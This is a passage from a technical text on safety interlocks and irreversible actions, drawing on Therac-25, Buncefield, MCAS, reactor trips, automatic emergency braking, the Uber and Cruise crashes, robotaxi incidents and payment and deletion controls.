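The same arithmetic applies to an interlock and the system it restrains. If one failure can both create the danger and disable the protection, they are not separate layers, however many components they contain. Buncefield's tank had three high-level alarms, all reading from the same gauge. When the gauge stuck below the alarm levels, none of them sounded. Boeing's MCAS, a flight-control function that could push an airliner's nose down, likewise acted on a single sensor.

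Power and what HSE calls utilities, such as the compressed air that drives valves, should also be separate. This matters most for interlocks that need energy to act, like the woodworking machine's electronic brake. For guard interlocks, ISO lists diverse energy sources and a mixture of switch types among its topics. The guard circuit's two opposite switches are one such mixture, and they detect even a removed guard, which a single switch can miss.

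An interlock should also run in a separate program from the system it restrains, and it should not accept commands from that system's account. A payment gate is of little use if the agent it restrains can log in as an administrator and raise the limit. At Buncefield, all control-room staff could change any setting in the gauging system, including the alarm levels, although the investigators found no sign that this contributed to the explosion.

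Physically separate safety devices can still depend on the same organisation. At Buncefield, the high-level switch was physically independent of the gauge, but the same contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge. The gauge stuck 14 times in just over three months, and staff recorded only some of these faults. The Competent Authority found that each device's unreliability increased the dependence on the other, and that management had never examined the two together. A calculation based on the failure rates of the parts would have missed these problems.

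### Therac-25

The designers of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, moved much of its protection from independent hardware into the software that also ran the treatment. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread the electron beam. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam with about 100 times as much current at a target, and a filter evened out and greatly weakened the resulting X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The main hazard was that the high-current beam could come on with the wrong equipment, or none, in its path.

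An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits to monitor the beam and mechanical interlocks to prevent unsafe operation. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25. One programmer had written the Therac-25's software over several years, building on code from older models. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability of "Computer selects wrong energy" at 10⁻¹¹ and the probability of it selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either figure.

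A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. The estimated doses in the accidents were far higher.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Skin grafts, minor disability |
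| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April; already had terminal cancer |

In both Tyler accidents, the technician typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor back and changed it to "e". The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and during most of that time the program did not register changes. If she finished the correction within those eight seconds, the screen and the turntable changed to match it, but the beam settings did not. The overdose then saturated the instrument that measured the dose, so the display showed an underdose. In March she pressed the key to proceed, as she normally would, and the machine fired again. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, but the hospital's physicist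 and the technician did so after the second accident, once they realised that it depended on typing fast.

The second Yakima accident had a different cause. Before treatment, the program checked the turntable's position unless a certain variable was zero. The program added one to this variable on every pass through the set-up routine. The variable could not hold a value above 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command just as the variable rolled over, so the program skipped the check and the beam came on at full energy with no target in place.

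The Therac-20 is an unusually good comparison because its software also contained the Tyler error. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that fuses and breakers on the machine there tripped whenever new students arrived and edited the treatment data in odd ways. He traced this to the same bug. The Therac-20's hardware circuits kept the beam off, so the bug was only a nuisance.

AECL had several chances to restore such protection. After the Hamilton accident, it blamed a small position switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It claimed that its modifications had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". Canada's radiation regulator and a consultant to the clinic both asked for an independent sensor on the turntable, but AECL did not install one at the time. When the first Yakima patient developed burns, the hospital's staff ruled out an overdose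 partly because of the claimed improvement.

Leveson and Turner recount that in February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation, and told AECL to add a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software does. Leveson and Turner advise engineers to keep standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control, and never to design a system in which one software error can be catastrophic.

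### Faults that have no failure rate

The formula λT/2 suits a relay, which works until it fails at some random moment, but a programming error is present in every copy from the first day. The Tyler bug caused a failure only when someone edited the treatment data quickly in a particular order. A proof test cannot remove such an error, and a second channel running the same code would fail on the same input, which amounts to a β of 100%.

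People disagree about whether an interlock's reliability can be expressed as a probability when it depends on software. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, argues that specific software flaws cannot be assessed probabilistically, and that anyone who knew enough about a flaw to calculate its probability could fix it instead. She reports that in every software-related accident she had studied over 30 years, a probabilistic assessment had helped convince managers that the accident could not happen. This is a serious warning, but a sample of accidents leaves out any systems with similar assessments that never failed.

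*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* models software that acts on demand as a Bernoulli process, with the same small probability of failure on every demand. The program itself does not change, so the randomness comes from which inputs arrive. About 3,000 successful trials in a row support a failure probability below 0.001 with 95% confidence, because a worse system would probably have failed at least once. Supporting a probability below 0.0001 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 successful trials in a row.

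However, the trials must resemble real use, which can change over time. The Tyler clinic treated more than 500 patients before its first overdose. Even if each patient counted as a fair trial, that record would show only that the risk was below about 0.6% per patient. The trials also differed from one another, because the technician typed faster with experience, and this made the machine more dangerous even though its software had not changed.

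The same problem is harder to solve in learned components, such as a neural network that recognises pedestrians. Nobody can inspect the network to find all the inputs on which it fails, and its error rate on a test set applies only to similar inputs. An attacker will look for inputs that make it fail.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

Standards bodies have so far dealt with this mainly by distinguishing the roles AI can play. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. It describes properties, risks and methods, but leaves requirements to a successor, TS 22440.

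The successor has three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024, and the comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed in April 2026. The *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, Britain's national standards body, gives the guidance part much the same scope as the 2024 report. BSI also lists machine learning and the effect of security threats on safety in that scope.

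Carmakers have a comparable set of standards, described in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025). ISO 26262 covers random hardware faults and systematic faults, ISO 21448 covers functions that fall short even when nothing has broken, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI. None of these standards provides a failure rate, λ, for a neural network. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that measures such as the rate of unsafe actions could serve as evidence in a safety analysis. Such a rate comes from trials, so it has the same limits as the figure of 500 patients at Tyler.

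A more cautious design puts a conventional interlock around the AI. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing a hard-to-verify AI component with a simpler monitor that detects the AI's failures and moves the car to a safe state. The AI might perform a function rated D, the car industry's strictest integrity level, while engineers verify the monitor to level B. They can then apply the usual hardware calculations to the monitor and assume that the AI may fail at any time. But the monitor can catch only failures that somebody has specified, and if it relies on the same camera as the AI, a dirty lens can cause both to fail.

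## Interlocks that force an action

An interlock that forces an action moves a system into a new condition, so the interlock's designer must decide in advance what that condition should be. In the theory of program monitors, an edit automaton simply inserts the missing action. Outside a computer, the action takes time and may meet obstacles, and somebody may be trying to do the opposite.

Sensors detect a condition, and logic compares it with a threshold. The interlock then takes control from the user or the controller, completes the action, and hands control back.

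### Reactor trips

In a pressurised water reactor, electromagnetic grippers hold neutron-absorbing control rods above the core. An emergency shutdown, or trip, cuts the grippers' current, and the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, four channels track the reactor's power by measuring the flow of neutrons. *RPS/SSPS*, a study site's summary of Salem's safety documents, lists one trip threshold as 109% of rated power on any two of the four channels. Once breakers cut the current, staff can't use their controls to hold or lift the rods, because the grippers have no power.

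In its draft review plan, *Reactor Trip System* (2015), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) advises designers to measure at least two different quantities for each type of accident, rather than rely only on duplicates of one sensor. The system can then still detect the danger if one measurement is wrong. It should also go into a safe mode if it loses power or somebody disconnects it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes a reactor in which a failed sensor counts as a sign of danger and trips its channel. The reactor keeps running unless the other channel trips as well.

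IEEE 603, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, requires a protective action to continue to completion once it starts, whether a person or the automatic system started it. It also requires a deliberate act by the staff to return to normal. A protective action tends to remove the condition that triggered it. Power drops below 109% soon after the rods enter the core, and an interlock that simply followed the reading would then end the trip early.

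Section 50.55a(h) of the NRC's regulations gives the standard legal force. According to the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), applications filed since May 1999 must meet the 1991 edition. Many older plants may use an earlier standard, IEEE 279, whose definition of a protective function also includes "the initiation and completion of the protective action". In December 2025 the NRC proposed adopting the 2018 edition, which requires designers to address failures that could disable several channels together.

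At the Salem nuclear plant, on 22 and 25 February 1983, both trip breakers stayed closed when the automatic shutdown signal arrived. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes this to excessive wear from improper maintenance of the relays that should have opened the breakers. Staff shut the reactor down by hand both times, using a control that also worked the breakers through a second mechanism. On the 22nd they acted so promptly that nobody noticed the automatic trip had failed, and the plant went back into service with the same breakers.

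A completed trip doesn't make a reactor safe, because just after shutdown the fuel still gives off about 6% of its full-power heat, and pumps must keep running to carry that heat away. Emergency equipment often has its own trips, which shut it down to prevent damage. The NRC's *Issue 110* describes how plants bypass some of these in an emergency. Designers disable these trips, but not the reactor trip, because stopping the equipment would be worse than risking damage to it. A bypassed trip still sounds an alarm in the control room, and staff must have enough time to respond.

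### Positive train control

Positive train control (PTC) takes over when a train's driver fails to slow down or stop. Congress required it in October 2008, a month after a commuter train whose driver had been texting ran a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* gives the original deadline as the end of 2015; Congress later extended it to 2018, and to 2020 for railroads that met certain conditions. PTC now covers 57,536 route-miles, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026).

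The federal rule, in Part 236, Subpart I, of the railroad regulations, lists what a PTC system must "reliably and functionally prevent". In the *PTC System Information* page of the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the four events are:

- collisions between trains
- derailments caused by excessive speed
- trains entering an established work zone
- trains passing through a main-line switch set in the wrong position

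In positive train control (PTC), a computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position and speed and calculates its stopping distance. It warns the driver as the train nears the limit, then applies the brakes if the driver hasn't slowed enough. A train travelling at 60 mph and slowing at 0.3 metres per second squared needs about 1.2 kilometres to stop, so PTC has to act long before the train passes the signal. The train overruns if the computer overestimates the braking power, but a computer that greatly underestimates it will stop trains that their drivers had under control.

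According to the FRA (2022), PTC sometimes enforces only restricted speed rather than a complete stop. Restricted speed is slow enough to stop within half the distance the driver can see, and no more than 20 mph. The driver still has to avoid hitting anything, and low-speed collisions remain possible.

### Automatic emergency braking

A train's computer has a map of the signals ahead. A car with automatic emergency braking (AEB) has to identify the obstacle for itself, usually with cameras and radar, and estimate the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. A car moving at speed v with a maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Dividing that distance by v gives the last moment at which full braking can still prevent a collision with something stationary:

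time to collision = v/2a

Swerving takes about the same time at any speed. Moving 2 metres sideways at an acceleration of 5 m/s² takes √(2 × 2/5), or about 0.9 seconds. The table uses an assumed braking deceleration of 8 m/s² and leaves out the short delay before the brakes reach full force.

| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.5 seconds before impact | 0.9 seconds |
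| 50 km/h | 0.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 80 km/h | 1.4 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

At 30 km/h, the car can wait to brake until the driver can no longer avoid the obstacle, and still stop in time. At 80 km/h, it has to brake half a second before that point, when an alert driver might be about to steer around the obstacle. To avoid crashes at high speed, the system must therefore sometimes brake unnecessarily, because if it waits until a crash is otherwise certain, it can only reduce the impact.

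Automatic emergency braking (AEB) still prevents many crashes. In a 2017 study, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, compared police-reported crash rates for cars with and without it. Cars with only a collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than cars with neither system, and cars with both did so 50% less often. This suggests that automatic braking prevents many crashes that a warning alone would not. Her later study of pedestrian AEB found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but no reduction on unlit roads in the dark.

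The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the US rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB), Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), in May 2024, and estimated that it would save at least 360 lives a year. AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking* reports that the brakes must apply automatically at forward speeds above 6.2 mph when a collision with a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian is imminent. This requirement applies up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians. In track tests, cars must avoid touching the vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, although in the fastest tests the driver also brakes, but not hard enough to avoid a collision. Some tests take place in darkness, and two check for false braking by driving the car over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars. Manufacturers may not fit a switch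 whose sole purpose is to turn AEB off, except in police vehicles.

Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply with the rule. David Harkey, president of the insurers' institute, welcomed the rule but called the delay unnecessary, according to Carrier Management (2024). The carmakers' trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, arguing that the no-contact requirement was impracticable.

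The changes to the rule so far have been small. In November 2024 NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarified the warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian test and rejected the petitioners' other requests. The new administration then postponed the amendments' effective date from 27 January to 20 March 2025, but left the 2029 deadline unchanged. In April 2026 Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the litigation and the regulatory freeze had nevertheless left carmakers unsure when the rule would take effect, and in what form.

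### Minimal risk manoeuvres

AEB returns control to the driver within seconds. A fully automated vehicle may have no driver, so it needs a state it can stay in until help arrives. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the terms for approving such vehicles for use in predefined areas, on fixed routes and for automated parking. The Commission has since amended it, and the current consolidated version dates from March 2026.

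The 2022 text defines a minimal risk manoeuvre as one "aimed at minimising risks in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition". The resulting minimal risk condition is a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". A manufacturer must explain in its application how the vehicle falls back to this manoeuvre when something fails.

An attendant in the vehicle, or a remote assistant if that is safe, may ask the system to begin the manoeuvre. Once the vehicle has stopped, they may ask it to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. Neither may drive the vehicle. The automated system keeps control throughout and must carry out their requests safely.

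Under this definition, the safe state is always a stop, and the risk it reduces is that of a crash, so a car stopped across the entrance to a fire station could meet the definition.

### MCAS and the single sensor

An airliner cannot stop in flight. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high. MCAS activated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor indicated a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds.

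The aircraft had two of these angle sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the control column. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabiliser from pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled that cut-out for MCAS, which was meant to work while pilots were pulling back.

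On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high, according to the 2019 report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT. MCAS, automatic flight-control software that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual, pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain countered it each time. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric stabiliser motor and landed safely.

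The KNKT traced the reliance on one sensor to Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise and correct an unintended activation within seconds. Boeing therefore judged such an activation manageable, and under that judgement one sensor met the certification requirements. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic.

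In March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 faced a similar false reading. One sensor showed 74.5 degrees while the other never rose above about 15. The crew switched off the stabiliser motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but could not turn the stabiliser by hand at the speed they were flying. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said that the Ethiopian report gave too little attention to the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power.

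The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts once per event, and the pilots can always overcome it with the column. When the sensor data is unreliable, the safe state for this interlock is to do nothing, because the aircraft remains controllable without MCAS. There is no equally good reason to keep running a reactor whose trip system has failed.

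### Uber's delayed braking

Uber's engineers also worried about false braking, and their fix left a test car with almost no emergency braking. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with a test driver behind the wheel. It hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The NTSB reconstructed the collision in its 2019 report.

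The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software had no category for a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her previous positions each time the classification changed, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second, a delay the company called action suppression, so that the system could check the hazard or the driver could take over. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car would only sound an alert and slow gently. It did this 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg at about 39 mph and killed her.

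By the formula for AEB, a car travelling at 43 mph and braking at 7 m/s² must start braking at least 1.4 seconds before impact to stop in time. Immediate braking at 1.2 seconds would therefore have been too late to avoid her, but it could have reduced the impact speed to about 15 mph. Uber's rule prevented hard braking when the car could not avoid a collision.

The Volvo also had factory AEB, which Uber's system disabled while it was driving. Uber was concerned that the two radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its AEB active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was evaluating its own product, but the margin is large.

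That left only the test driver to brake in an emergency. She had been looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The alert meant to get her attention sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond.

### Cruise's second movement

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, as Uber's car should have done, but it still hit her, ran over her and stopped with her underneath. It then moved again, causing further harm.

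The car then set off again to pull over. The engineering firm Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Its analysis was published with the report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2024). The car was supposed to clear the road after a side impact if it could still drive, but to stay where it was after a frontal collision. The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. The car dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph, before it detected a problem with its wheels and stopped. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on.

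California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it believed Cruise had withheld information about the second movement. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. It told NHTSA in its recall report that the cars might pull over after a collision when they should stay stopped, and it changed the software to address this.

Moving to the kerb after a crash often reduces the danger, because a damaged car in a live lane can cause another collision. But the rule should also have required that nobody was under the car, which the car's software could not reliably check. After a car hits a person, staying put is a better default because a blocked lane can be cleared later, while injuries from a second movement may be permanent.

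### Robotaxis that stop in the road

A vehicle that stays put can also hurt people if it blocks an ambulance. In February 2023 a driverless taxi from Waymo, Google's sister company, held up traffic in San Francisco because a rear door was not quite shut. A photograph in Putman's article for Police1 shows a reporter and a Waymo manager trying to work out why the car won't move. The door interlock was probably working as designed, but it left the car blocking traffic.

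Fleets can produce the same failure on a larger scale. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat the junctions as four-way stops, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff first. Waymo later said that a spike in these requests created a backlog, which left cars waiting in the road. A single cause stopped many vehicles, much as one shared fault can disable every channel of an interlock.

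Waymo cars clogged San Francisco again during the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie cited reports that "public safety manual overrides did not work as designed". He asked the state for a working override system and proof that the fleets could handle large incidents. Waymo replied that it had supported some of the city's biggest events and was working with officials on the lessons.

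*New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* describes a video of a Waymo car blocking an ambulance after a gunman killed three people at a bar in Austin, Texas. Texas has since introduced licensing and required emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to automated vehicle developers about what the agency called a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. Some cars had blocked ambulances, and others had driven into emergency scenes. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* quotes him as saying that such scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". He demanded solutions by the end of the month.

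California went further by setting time limits. In April, the California DMV announced rules (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026) that require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds (KTVU, *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*). When officials send an electronic order to clear an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave the area and avoid it (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). In October, the state added penalties for companies whose vehicles block emergency services for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026).

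These deadlines compel a second action to correct the first. They also rest on the assumption that the car can move safely, which was the mistake central to the Cruise crash. A company could meet the two-minute limit by making its cars drive off sooner, which would make them more dangerous to anyone lying nearby.

Regulators also cannot simply prefer that a car keep moving. In November 2026 California's DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links the order to encounters with construction zones. *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) reports that one car had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. Waymo then paused freeway driving throughout the US.

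A stop is therefore safe only in some surroundings, and the interlock has to detect whether it is in them. When it can't, the designer has to choose the less harmful error. A car that may have hit someone should usually stay still until a person has checked, but a car whose confidence score has merely dropped at a dark junction should more often move slowly out of the way.

### Who answers for an action the user did not choose

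A driver who brakes for no reason and is hit from behind would be expected to explain why, but when automatic emergency braking (AEB) activates for no reason, the driver made no decision. The manufacturer chose the sensors, the threshold and the braking force, so the natural complaint is about the design, under product liability law. Anyone who later changes the vehicle can also be responsible. AftermarketNews reports NHTSA's conclusion that repair businesses and firms that alter new cars must not put vehicles out of compliance with FMVSS 127.

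Traffic law has begun to follow the same reasoning. California police could stop a driverless car but had nobody to ticket, as New Mobility News' *No driver, no excuse* (2026) explains. Since 1 July 2026, they have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* notes that the underlying law sets no specific punishment for companies that accumulate notices.

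Manufacturers can reply that the user still had a duty to intervene. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the Uber test driver's failure to watch the road, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. But the NTSB also blamed Uber for poor oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Courts can also divide responsibility, as a Florida jury did in 2025 between Tesla and a driver using its Autopilot system.

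The reply is strongest when the user had a fair chance to act. Salem's staff had instruments showing that the trip had failed, training for that event, and a working manual control. The Lion Air pilots had a switch that would have saved them, but Boeing had not told them about the system that was pushing the nose down. It is hard to hold users to a duty that the manufacturer did not include in the manual, even though its safety analysis relied on them to perform it.

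A robotaxi passenger has no controls, so any duty to intervene belongs to the operator and its remote staff. US Senator Markey (2026), who investigated these staff, told NHTSA that companies' policies and qualifications for them "vary widely". If an operator relies on remote staff to release stopped cars, their number and training are part of the interlock. If 500 cars stop at once and 20 staff are available, each person has 25 cars to release, and at a minute per car the last ones block the road for 25 minutes.

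## Controls on actions that cannot be undone

Designers put their strictest controls on actions that cannot be undone, such as dropping a bomb or injecting a drug. A robotaxi that stops in the wrong place, by contrast, can move again once somebody releases it. Before adding the strictest controls, designers have to decide which actions need them.

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects in the time available with acceptable effort or expense. Whether an action is irreversible can therefore change from day to day. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted its main database by mistake. This would have been a minor problem with a working backup, but none of GitLab's five backup methods was working properly. The company recovered most of the data only because somebody happened to have made a copy six hours earlier.

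### Degrees of reversibility

The table sorts examples by what it would take to put things right.

| | Easy to undo | Possible to undo until a deadline | Replaceable at a price | Beyond repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data deletion | File in a recycle bin | Records the provider keeps for 30 more days | Records that staff can retype from paper | Only copy of an experiment's results |
| Payment | Transfer scheduled for tomorrow | Transfer the bank is still holding | Money that a court or insurer restores | Money a vanished fraudster has spent |
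| Drug | Dose drawn up but not given | Opioid overdose, while an antidote can still work | Overdose that means a hospital stay but no lasting harm | Vincristine injected into the spine |
| Demolition | Building marked for demolition | Charges laid but not fired | Ordinary house | Medieval church |
| Weapons release | Weapon armed but not released | Missile that its crew can still divert | Empty vehicle destroyed | People killed |

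(Vincristine is a cancer drug that doctors give into a vein. In the spinal fluid it is almost always fatal.)

A deadline for undoing an action is useful only if somebody notices the mistake before it passes. If people take ten days on average to notice a wrong deletion, and the chance of noticing is the same each day until they do, a provider that keeps deleted records for seven days could recover about half of those deleted by mistake. One that keeps them for 30 days could recover 95%.

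Sometimes it takes years to find out how reversible an action was. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them nearly $900 million. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. A court ruled in 2021 that they could keep it, and an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2022.

Software tends to reduce the question of whether an action can be undone to a yes or a no. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads an AI agent's plan before any of it runs, with an "irreversibility flag" on each step. The flag is only as accurate as the knowledge used to set it, so it will be wrong in cases like GitLab's if whoever sets it has not checked the backups.

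### Delays, escrow and cancellation windows

Often the best control is to make the action reversible. With delayed deletion, the delete command only hides a record, and a separate program erases it weeks later. In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. A cancellation window delays an order so that the person who gave it can withdraw it. Gmail's "undo send" works this way, waiting up to 30 seconds before sending a message. Since October 2024 British banks have been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reason to suspect fraud.

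A delay also lets an interlock enforce more kinds of rules. Ray's gate cannot guarantee that a payment will be confirmed later if the payment takes effect at once. With escrow, the recipient can confirm that the third party has the money while the sender can still get it back.

A delay before permanent deletion fails when nobody checks the deleted records before it ends, or when one account can both delete the records and empty the bin. Attackers who hold data to ransom often destroy the backups first. Privacy law may also limit how long a firm can keep data that a customer has asked it to erase. A delay cannot recall information that has already leaked.

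### Stages

Staging splits an irreversible act into steps, with a check before each one. A demolition crew cuts off the gas, searches the building, lays the charges and only then connects the firing circuit. A software team with 10,000 accounts to delete can delete 100, wait a day for complaints, and then delete the rest.

Carrying out an irreversible action in stages catches mistakes that show up early. Suppose a team is deleting 10,000 accounts in batches of 100. If the whole list is wrong, the first batch will reveal it after a hundredth of the damage. But if only 50 of the accounts are on the list by mistake, there is about a 60% chance that the first batch contains none of them, and the team will go ahead with more confidence than before. Staging also fails when people treat each finished step as a reason to take the next. Some halfway states are also dangerous, such as a building with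 half its supports cut.

### Caps on the total

A cap limits the damage when other checks have failed, but capping each action separately isn't enough. In February 2016 thieves sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 payment orders in the name of Bangladesh's central bank, totalling nearly $1 billion. The New York Fed paid five, worth $101 million, before it stopped the rest. A cap on the day's total would have set a maximum loss however many orders the thieves sent. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes through a large number of orders that were individually ordinary.

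When a cap limits the loss in each period, the largest possible loss is the cap multiplied by the number of periods the fault affects before someone notices it. With a cap of £10,000 a day, a fault that starts on Friday evening and is noticed on Monday morning can cost up to £40,000, because it affects four calendar days.

Some medical caps apply over a patient's lifetime. Doxorubicin, another cancer drug, causes heart damage that builds up over the years, so doctors add up every dose a patient has ever had. The cap fails if the patient changes hospitals and the total doesn't follow. A software cap can fail in the same way when each account or agent has its own counter. Timing can also defeat a cap. If two copies of a gate both read a total of £900 against a limit of £1,000, each will allow a £100 payment, bringing the total to £1,100. To prevent this, the gate has to reserve the amount before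 it releases the payment.

### Two people and separated means

Two-person authorisation guards against one person's mistake or malice. If each of two people misses one error in ten, and they err independently, both will miss only one in a hundred.

People who must jointly approve an action often don't err independently. Citibank's procedure required three people to approve the Revlon payment, and all three did because they shared a mistaken belief about which boxes on the screen would keep the loan principal inside the bank. Differences in rank can also lead two people to make the same mistake. In Nottingham in January 2001, a junior doctor about to inject vincristine into the spine of an 18-year-old asked whether that was the right route. The senior doctor supervising him said yes, and the patient died. A second approver helps most when they work from the original order rather than the first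 person's account of it, and can refuse without penalty. A rule requiring more than one approver also fails if colleagues lend each other their passwords.

Physical separation keeps the things needed for a disaster apart, so someone must take an extra physical step to cause one. Many hospital pharmacies now supply vincristine in a small infusion bag, which is hard to mistake for a spinal injection, and manufacturers make spinal needles with connectors that ordinary syringes don't fit. A blaster keeps the key of the firing device in a pocket while others are near the charges. Commands sent over the network can't reach a backup disk on a shelf. Separation fails when somebody, for convenience, fits an adaptor, cuts a spare key or leaves the backup disk plugged in.

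### When a review pays for itself

All these controls cost time or money, and a simple rule shows when one of them, a review before the action, is worth it. Let c be the cost of a review, L the loss from an error, p the chance that the action is an error, and r the share of errors the reviewer catches. A review pays when

r × p × L > c, or p > c / (r × L)

If a review costs 20 and an error costs 1,000,000, a review that catches every error is worth its cost when the chance of error exceeds 1 in 50,000. If the review catches only half the errors, the chance must exceed 1 in 25,000.

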